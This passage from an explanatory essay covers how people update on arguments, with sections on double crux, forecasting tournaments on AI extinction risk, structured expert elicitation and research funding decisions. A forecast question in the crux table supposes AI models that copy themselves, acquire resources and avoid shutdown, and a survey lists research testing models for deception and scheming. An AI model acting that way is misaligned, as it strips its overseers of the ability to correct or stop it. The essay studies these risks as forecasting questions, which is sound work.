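| If P1 is true | 27.5% | 5% | 0.193 |
| If P1 is false | 45% | 45% | 0 |

To find the expected disagreement, they need one probability for P1. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The funder's odds are 1.5 to 1 and the critic's are 19 to 1, so the compromise is √(1.5 × 19), or 5.3 to 1, which is 84%. The expected disagreement is 0.84 × 0.193, or 0.163, so learning P1 should remove about 30% of the current disagreement, which would make it an excellent crux. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about P2 and whether researchers could adapt the methods.

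The result can also be negative. If the same news would make an optimist more optimistic and a pessimist more pessimistic, they should expect to disagree more after hearing it.

### Beliefs that rest on many weak reasons

The philosophical objection to double crux is that many beliefs don't have cruxes. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that people usually hold a considered belief for many reasons, none of them decisive. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim and finds ten independent reasons for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Their probability rises to 90%. If an opponent then refutes one, it falls to 88%. Asking this person for their crux invites them to name one reason and exaggerate its importance.

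Comparing probabilities can show that a claimed crux is exaggerated. If giving up C would really make someone give up B, they can't consistently be surer of B than of C. The funder is 65.5% sure that the methods won't carry over but only 60% sure of P1, so P1 can't be a crux for that belief in the strict sense. It can still be a crux for a decision, if the funder would renew the grants with H at 45% but not at 27.5%.

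People who teach the technique reply that few beliefs come from careful weighing, so a single consideration often accounts for most of a belief. They also say that many reasons can depend on one background assumption. A person may believe that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics, but all of these stop mattering if they learn that they are standing on the Moon. In one real conversation about open borders, the two people had very different ideas of how many migrants would come, and they could look up figures on that. Instructors also say that the technique works better for quick disagreements about what to do, between people who want the same things, than for large theoretical questions.

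People who use cruxes disagree about how many a typical belief has. One has said there is surprisingly often just one, and another that there are usually several. The number matters because someone who expects only one crux will stop looking after finding it.

Lewis also suspects that the benefits come from people having already agreed to cooperate and to consider changing their minds before they look for cruxes, and that the search itself adds nothing. Defenders answer that giving people cruxes to look for makes them behave open-mindedly, which simply telling them to be open-minded rarely does.

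A good experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same encouragement to cooperate and teaching only one of them to look for cruxes. The existing evidence is much weaker, consisting of several hundred successes reported by the Center for Applied Rationality, instructors' impressions of their own workshops, and an informal side-by-side trial. Sabien says no one has formally studied the technique yet.

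### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on AI risk is the most thorough attempt so far to find cruxes in a large disagreement. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in various threats to humanity took part alongside *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants forecast the chances of disaster and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Discussion did little to change either group's forecasts.

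In a 2025 analysis in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, summarised on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, the organisers say they think the result would be puzzling if the participants had been good Bayesians. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. They report, in support, that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

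Some readers had a simpler explanation, that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute designed its next project partly to test this explanation.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to test their disagreement. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the scientific version, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many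 of them.

This time the participants studied the arguments closely. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

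| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the concerned group's five-point fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. According to the later journal version, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, neither group changed its long-term estimates.

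One sceptic found a flaw in their own forecast. They had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. A forecast should already include any increase the forecaster expects to make, so the sceptic multiplied theirs by ten, although the result was still tiny.

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, and judged that each could summarise the other's case well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had missed the concerned group's opening argument. Each group had made the outcome that the other expected look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival would require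 many things to go right.

The groups were much closer on longer-term questions, and much of their apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, either through extinction or through a large fall in population or well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

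### The cruxes they found

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four others. For each question they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the chance if the answer was no. These are some of the results:

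| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
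| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

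Rosenberg and colleagues expect the question about evaluators to bring the groups closer together than any other question. For the median pair of opponents, they expect the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics said that a demonstration would persuade them where theory had not, but they thought one very unlikely by 2030. If the concerned group is right about how likely a demonstration is, the median sceptic should expect to learn about 120 times as much from this question as they now expect to.

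Other people's opinions mattered a great deal. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the median concerned participant, the most informative of the 2030 questions was whether respected safety researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people one trusts change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new. These cruxes are genuine, but they don't identify an experiment to run. If the funder's best answer is "I'd stop the grants if my most sensible colleague lost faith in them", the funder should ask that colleague what would cause the loss of faith.

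Economic growth, which people often discuss as a warning sign, was uninformative for the median member of either group. The rankings are rough, because each group had only eleven people. In repeated samples drawn from the same participants, the sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others about 75% of the time, and much of the order below it was noise.

Nobody found a better crux partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%, so no question can look very promising to them. The long gap between 2030 and 2100 is another reason. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. If Lewis is right that beliefs rest on many weak reasons, each question will look weak on its own, even if ten answers together would change someone's mind. The project's results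 fit his account well, at least for this dispute, but they don't rule out cruxes the participants didn't think of.

### What happened to the forecasts

Both groups did badly on the shorter-term forecasts that can already be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the results that AI achieved on several benchmarks.

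Faster AI progress than the sceptics expected need not make them much more worried. In the 2023 project, they said that an AI solution to one of the famous mathematical problems would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group said it would make them slightly less worried. So by both groups' own forecasts, a real surprise about AI's abilities would leave their disagreement roughly where it was. Writing down conditional forecasts in advance stops either side from claiming the result as a victory afterwards. But these were ten-minute estimates, and someone who keeps being surprised in the same direction has grounds to doubt the rest of their picture too. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a good record on forecasts for 2030 should count towards trusting someone's forecasts for 2100.

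### One evening at Harvard

A single public event seems to have shifted people's estimates, which eight weeks of debate failed to do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares how likely 89 people thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%.

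The jump in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoints, so the median can move by 20 points when a few people switch to the next range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35 people, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift. The ratio compares how probable the 35 changed answers are under two explanations. In the first, each person who moved had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which is the figure that fits the data best. In the second, up and down were equally likely. The ratio is therefore a measure of statistical significance. It shows that the evening pushed people's answers upwards, but it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence that AI is dangerous.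 Someone who went from 50% to 70% treated what they heard as evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3.

The survey can't show whether a shift of 2.3 was too large, too small or about right, because a skilled speaker can move an audience towards a false claim as well as a true one. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. There was no matching event with a speaker from the other side.

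Prior knowledge made a large difference. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The arguments may have been good ones that the experts had already taken into account, or weak ones to which the experts knew the replies. The 2023 participants resembled the Harvard experts more than the newcomers, so their failure to change their estimates doesn't show that the arguments on either side were worthless. Similarly, a funder new to interpretability will probably find the first good letter more persuasive than somebody who had read ten would.

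### Scientists who test their disagreements

Scientists in an adversarial collaboration can usually test their disagreement with an experiment, which gives them an advantage over people arguing about 2100. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Many in the last group said that the work had shown when each theory holds. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but do become slightly more open-minded.

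These are participants' own accounts of their open-mindedness, all from projects that had finished or nearly finished. No participant said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Both sides can't have come out ahead every time, so scholars whose theories did badly may have declined to answer, or people may read mixed results in their own favour. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would take part in another such project, and most thought the research was better than their usual work.

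Participants told Isch and colleagues that it helps to have a neutral arbiter and to write everything down beforehand, including what each side would believe after each possible result. The funder and the critic could do the same before the laboratory compares the two kinds of model. The funder would write down 31.9% for H if few features match and 39.2% if many do, and the critic would write down their own two figures. If the critic's figures are nearly the same, the comparison is not a crux for the critic, and the two sides can look for a better test before anyone pays for this one.

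## Asking several experts and combining their answers

The funder and the critic could agree on a crux and both misjudge it, especially if neither knows frontier models well. The funder could then pay a few specialists to assess the letter through *structured expert elicitation*, which collects and combines their answers by a fixed procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise the practice in 1975, according to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018). It found that its experts disagreed widely, which raised the question of whose answers to trust.

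In most elicitations, experts estimate a quantity, such as a cost or a number of infections. The funder wants to know how far one letter should move a belief, so the experts have to give estimates before and after reading it.

### Eight steps for one letter

1. **Choose the experts.** Groups of 5 to 12 people usually improve on individuals, with little gain beyond that, according to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. Variety matters because people with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel.
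2. **Fix the question.** Everyone estimates the checkable version of H from the argument map, in which some team has to predict correctly how a frontier model behaves.
3. **Take private estimates.** Each expert gives a probability for H and says whether they have met the critic's argument before.
4. **Show the letter.**
5. **Take second estimates, with reasons,** again in private.
6. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's figures and reasons.
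7. **Revise.** Each expert gives a final private estimate.
8. **Combine** the answers by a rule chosen before step 3, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the answer they wanted.

Suppose three experts take part (fewer than the funder should really use) and finish like this:

| | H before the letter | H at the end | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 43% | 0.5 |
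| Expert B | 20% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Expert C | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

A is more optimistic about H than B is, but finds the letter much more damaging to H. A funder who collected only final estimates would see that A's 43% is above the funder's own 40%, and might mistake A for a critic of the letter.

C may have given this figure because they think the argument is bad, or because they have known it for years and already allowed for it, which is the problem of old evidence again. If C answered "yes" at step 3, the funder should ask C the two questions from the evidence route instead.

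*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a similarly structured study. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The experts received a fact about a model rather than an argument, but they were also judging how much one piece of information should change a probability.

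### How much the experts should talk

Four well-known methods differ mainly in how much contact they allow and in what turns many answers into one.

| Method | Contact between experts | What produces the single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They read one another's estimates and reasons over several rounds | Convergence, or an average if they don't converge |
| IDEA | They discuss between two private estimates | An average, usually with equal weights |
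| Sheffield framework | They discuss with a facilitator after giving private estimates | A probability distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | Traditionally none, since a facilitator interviews each expert alone | An average weighted by test scores |

In a traditional Delphi study the experts stay anonymous, so nobody's opinion gets extra weight because they are famous, but they can't easily ask each other what they meant. In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the experts meet in a room and try to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This gives the funder a single answer with reasons for it, but a forceful speaker can influence that answer too much.

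IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and the eight steps above are adapted from it. Experts talk to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that they need not agree or even change their first estimate. For quantities, experts using IDEA usually give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% range directly.

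Asking experts for estimates quickly becomes a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave all four numbers for every risk factor at every level of AI capability, then attended an online workshop that superforecasters ran.

IDEA suits the critic's letter best. Discussion may reveal that A and C understood "predict correctly" differently, and the funder can still see any remaining disagreement in the final private estimates. In an earlier study by Hemming's team, discussion and feedback improved people's final judgements.

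The panel could also estimate the premises rather than H. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using Delphi for claims that no further argument supports. One of its examples is that an AI system "will be taken offline within 1 day" of a safety claim becoming false. Whether this happens depends on what a company's executives would do, and Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may have real predictive skill when an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour. The funder should therefore expect better answers about P1, which concerns how models work, than about P3, which concerns whether researchers will manage to adapt the methods.

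### From three answers to one

The funder can average the experts' likelihood ratios and apply the result to the original 40%. Ratios multiply, so the natural average is the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0, or 0.737. The odds on H fall from 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, to 0.667 × 0.737 = 0.491, which is a probability of 32.9%.

Alternatively, the funder can apply each ratio separately, which gives 25%, 34.8% and 40%, and average those to get 33.3%.

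The funder should not multiply the three ratios together without taking the root. That would give 21%, because it would treat the experts as if they had read three unrelated letters.

The geometric mean of odds has the technical advantage of giving the same result whether people combine their probabilities before or after updating on the same evidence. Statisticians call such a rule *externally Bayesian*. Suppose one person gives a claim 10% and another gives it 50%, and then both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 90%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 75% in either order. Ordinary averaging gives 79% if they combine first and 70% if they update first.

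The disadvantage of the geometric mean is that one extreme expert can dominate the result. If C had called the letter nearly conclusive, with a ratio of 0.01, the geometric mean would put H at 9.6%, the ordinary average at 20.1% and the median at 25%. When the results differ that much, the funder should go back to C's reasons, because the choice of rule now depends on whether the funder thinks C is right.

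Both calculations start from the funder's 40% and use the experts only to judge the letter. If the experts know much more about H itself than the funder does, the funder may do better to adopt the experts' final estimates, which average 36.5%.

### Cooke's classical model

So far the three experts have counted equally. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed weighting experts by their scores on a test. In the resulting *classical model*, experts answer the questions that matter and a set of *calibration questions*, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

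Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Those estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the lakes as they would have been without the invasive species. But the experts also estimated quantities that later appeared in official reports, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006.

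**The calibration score.** If an expert's values mean what they should, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The score measures how far the actual shares depart from these. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. With expected shares *p* and actual shares *s*, the departure is

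D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

For a well-calibrated expert who answers *M* questions, 2 × *M* × D follows roughly a known distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would depart at least this far through bad luck. With ten questions it works out like this:

| | Below the lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest value | Score |
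|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

No one can score above 0.83 with ten questions, because half an answer can't fall below the lowest value.

An expert can do fairly well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, the **information score**, rewards narrower ones. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range that covers every expert's answers and a little more. The formula has the same form as D, with the expert's 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% in place of *s*, and the share of the whole range that each interval occupies in place of *p*. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who says 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2, and one who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

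Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Information scores in a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. The standard version also gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, chosen so that the combined answer does best on the calibration questions.

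Suppose the funder's three experts had taken such a test:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Expert B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 43% |
| Expert C | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 (below the cut-off) |

The weighted average of A's 25% and B's 34.8% is 29.2%, compared with 33.3% when all three experts have equal weight. If only C had been above the cut-off, H would have stayed at 40% after the letter. The choice of experts matters far more here than the choice between two kinds of average.

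Such lopsided weights are common. In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two experts received any weight. Combining those two experts' answers gave a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weighted combination.

### Tests of performance weights

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts, or 27%, scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling someone statistically accurate. More than half scored below 0.005. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts fell short of the threshold. These people knew their subjects, but many couldn't say accurately how unsure they were. Reputation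 doesn't help identify those who can. In six panels that Colson and Cooke discuss, experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

Weighting experts by their test scores doesn't necessarily improve the combined answer. In an early comparison, performance weights nearly always beat equal weights, but the researchers had judged both on the same calibration questions they used to set the weights. Robert Clemen objected to this in 2008 and ran a different test. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and checked the prediction for the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

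Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined probability of tails drops to 32%. The tester then scores this forecast against the removed tail.

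Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the weights on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result that strong would happen about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

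"Beat" here means a higher product of calibration and information, which is also what the weights are designed to maximise. Out of sample, performance weights were slightly *worse* calibrated than equal weights but about twice as informative, so their product was higher. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of calibration worthwhile because doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% range. But the funder needs a single probability for H, so narrower ranges help it much less.

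For single-number predictions, the advantage of performance weighting is smaller. Cooke and colleagues took the plain average of experts' middle values as a benchmark. Its errors were typically 1.65 times those of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times those of an equal-weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. Performance weighting therefore reduced error by only a little over a tenth compared with equal weighting, and most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, while the middle values of both combined distributions were close to the true number, 200.

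Kevin Wilson and other statisticians have also suggested that experts may differ on these tests mostly because of tiredness, distraction or a lucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers to create 1,000 sets of imaginary experts. If real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration would exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. That happened in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. The result shows that some experts are consistently better than others on the calibration questions, but it is still an assumption that they are also better on the questions that matter.

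Cooke invented the model and co-wrote all three of these analyses, so independent evidence is valuable. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to 58 people in eight groups, who had predicted 13 quantities such as coral bleaching on the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weights could improve the groups' answers but were not guaranteed to. The scoring would also rate someone as statistically *inaccurate* if their middle value was exactly right on nine questions out of ten, because it counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the middle value, and nine hits there is far more than expected.

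Related calibration questions also cause problems, because an expert who gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports computer simulations in which the usual score marked about a quarter of one group of well-calibrated experts as inaccurate in one setting, compared with 9% for a score that accounted for the dependence between questions. On new questions, weights with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights, while weights without one did clearly better. A funder who uses the model should therefore be cautious about the cut-off, which gives most experts zero weight.

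### Why the value of research is hard to test people on

A good calibration question comes from the experts' own field, has an answer they don't know, and resembles the question that matters. General knowledge won't do, because experts are no better at it than other people and their scores don't carry over to their own subject. Hanea and Nane rank the possibilities, which for the funder might look like this:

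| | Answer not yet known | Answer known but not widely |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: what share of features will match when the laboratory compares the two kinds of model next month? | Acceptable: the same question about an unpublished comparison |
| Neighbouring subject | Acceptable: how well will a new method for image models work on larger ones? | Last resort: how did an old, obscure method do when somebody scaled it up? |

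Hanea and Nane recommend testing experts with at least 15 questions. The funder might find that many about laboratory measurements, but they would test whether someone can predict measurements rather than judge the value of a research direction. That judgment is harder to test because nobody observes what would have happened without the grants, the benefits may take decades, and experts already know how the famous cases turned out.

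The letter's likelihood ratio is even harder to check. In three years the funder may learn whether H was true, but it will never learn whether the correct ratio was 0.8 or 0.5. It can only check an expert's judgments across many cases. It could go back to the old grants, as in the evidence route, and see whether the expert's probabilities after reading the objections match how often the projects succeeded. These outcomes are yes-or-no, whereas the classical model is designed for continuous quantities. Hanea and Nane note that scoring probabilities of events reliably takes many more questions. They also warn against assuming that skill at one type of task transfers to another. In a couple of studies, people who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

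A funder with one letter and a few weeks should therefore use equal weights and focus on the question and the discussion. Weights based on a poor test could move H by several points while appearing more scientific than equal weights.

Language models can answer hundreds of calibration questions, which removes one of the obstacles. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the expert panel with models. It had panels of models predict success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks and compared the predictions with the published results. On the largest benchmark, the predicted rates were off by 2 to 4.5 percentage points on average, which is more than chance would explain but still small. Panels of the strongest models had a mean squared error of about 0.13 on individual tasks, compared with 0.16 for someone who always guessed the overall success rate. These results are encouraging for questions about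 measurable performance, but they don't show whether the models can judge an argument. Several copies of one model will also share the same blind spots, which is probably not true of A, B and C.

### A survey of 105 research areas

Funders more often take the simpler approach of asking many experts what is worth funding. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this for technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or for non-profits.

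The survey divided the field into 105 areas. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

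O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. These were the top five, followed by three areas of interpretability:

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
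| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
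| 55 | Foundations of interpretability | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Respondents generally preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. They also considered several areas important but too big for $10 million, such as controlling access to AI systems and securing their supply chains.

Small changes in the ratings could reorder the top areas. The leading area would have dropped to sixth place if one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 3. People also rated their own specialities, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether that inflated the scores. Two areas' scores may therefore differ only because different people rated them. The most reliable result is probably the one for the sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities in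 models, which had 16 raters and the strongest agreement of any area.

The experts disagreed sharply about the funder's kind of work, the analysis of features and circuits, which had the second-highest disagreement of any ranked area. Its seven importance ratings averaged 3.43, but the average doesn't show the dispute that the funder is trying to settle. The variance was 2.95, which is possible only if at least two experts strongly agreed that the work was important and at least one strongly disagreed.

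Cooke and colleagues distinguish sharply between surveys and structured expert judgement. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate their agreement with a statement rather than give a probability, and the respondents didn't take a calibration test or discuss their answers. A promise score of 10.86 can't be converted into a probability for H or an expected benefit per dollar. At most, the ratings could help the funder form a starting view of the direction as a whole, and they are almost two years old in a fast-moving field.

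The ratings provide no evidence about the effect of the critic's letter, because someone who gave feature analysis a 1 may have had P1 in mind, or the cost, or something the critic never mentioned. Measuring the letter's effect would require sending it to a random half of the respondents before they rated the area. With opinions this divided, detecting a half-point shift with 80% reliability would take about 185 people in each half. Asking the same people before and after they read the letter, as in the eight steps, would take far fewer, because comparing each person's two ratings removes the effect of existing disagreements about the area.

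## Turning a changed probability into a changed priority

The funder now has a new probability for H from the letters and the expert panel. To decide what should happen to the grants, it also needs to know how much good the research does if H is true, how much it does if H is false, and what else the money could buy.

Suppose a year's budget spent on small-model interpretability produces 100 units of benefit if H is true. If H is false it still produces 20, because it trains researchers. The best alternative produces 45 either way. The units are arbitrary. The expected value of small-model research is then

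100 × P(H) + 20 × (1 − P(H)) = 20 + 80 × P(H).

| | H | Value of small-model research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letters | 40% | 52 | Small models |
| After the first letter | 34.5% | 47.6 | Small models |
| After both letters | 29.25% | 43.4 | The alternative |

The first letter removed 4.4 units and the second removed 4.2, but only the second changed the choice. The options tie when 20 + 80 × P(H) = 45, at P(H) = 31.25%. P(H) was still above that point after the first letter.

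Knowing the tie point lets the funder ignore some disagreements. Starting from 40%, an argument changes the choice only if its likelihood ratio is below 0.68. The first letter's ratio was about 0.79 by the premise route and 0.75 by the evidence route, so the funder can keep the grants without deciding which was right. But the weighting of the three experts does affect the choice. Equal weights left the probability of H at 33.3%, while weights based on test scores lowered it to 29.2%, below the tie point, which would end the grants.

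The tie point also depends on three guesses about value. If the research produced 30 units with H false, the tie point would drop to 21.4% and neither letter would change the choice. If the alternative produced 50, the tie point would be 37.5% and the first letter alone would change it. The funder might therefore learn more by asking what became of the researchers it trained than by reading a third letter. If the research produced 46 units even with H false, there would be no tie point, and no argument against H could justify moving the money.

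### Dividing the budget

Few funders have to put everything into one direction, and the first grants in a direction usually do more good than later ones, because they go to the best projects. Suppose benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the benefit. If V₁ and V₂ are what the whole budget would produce in each direction, the best share for the first is

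V₁² / (V₁² + V₂²).

Small-model research should then get 57% of the budget before the letters, 53% after the first and 48% after both. Each letter now justifies a modest cut, and mistakes do less harm. Ignoring the second letter would lose less than 0.1 units out of about 62, compared with 1.6 out of 45 when the funder has to pick one direction.

This doesn't hold for research that needs a minimum size to work. Half a laboratory may produce nothing, in which case the choice is again between a whole laboratory and none.

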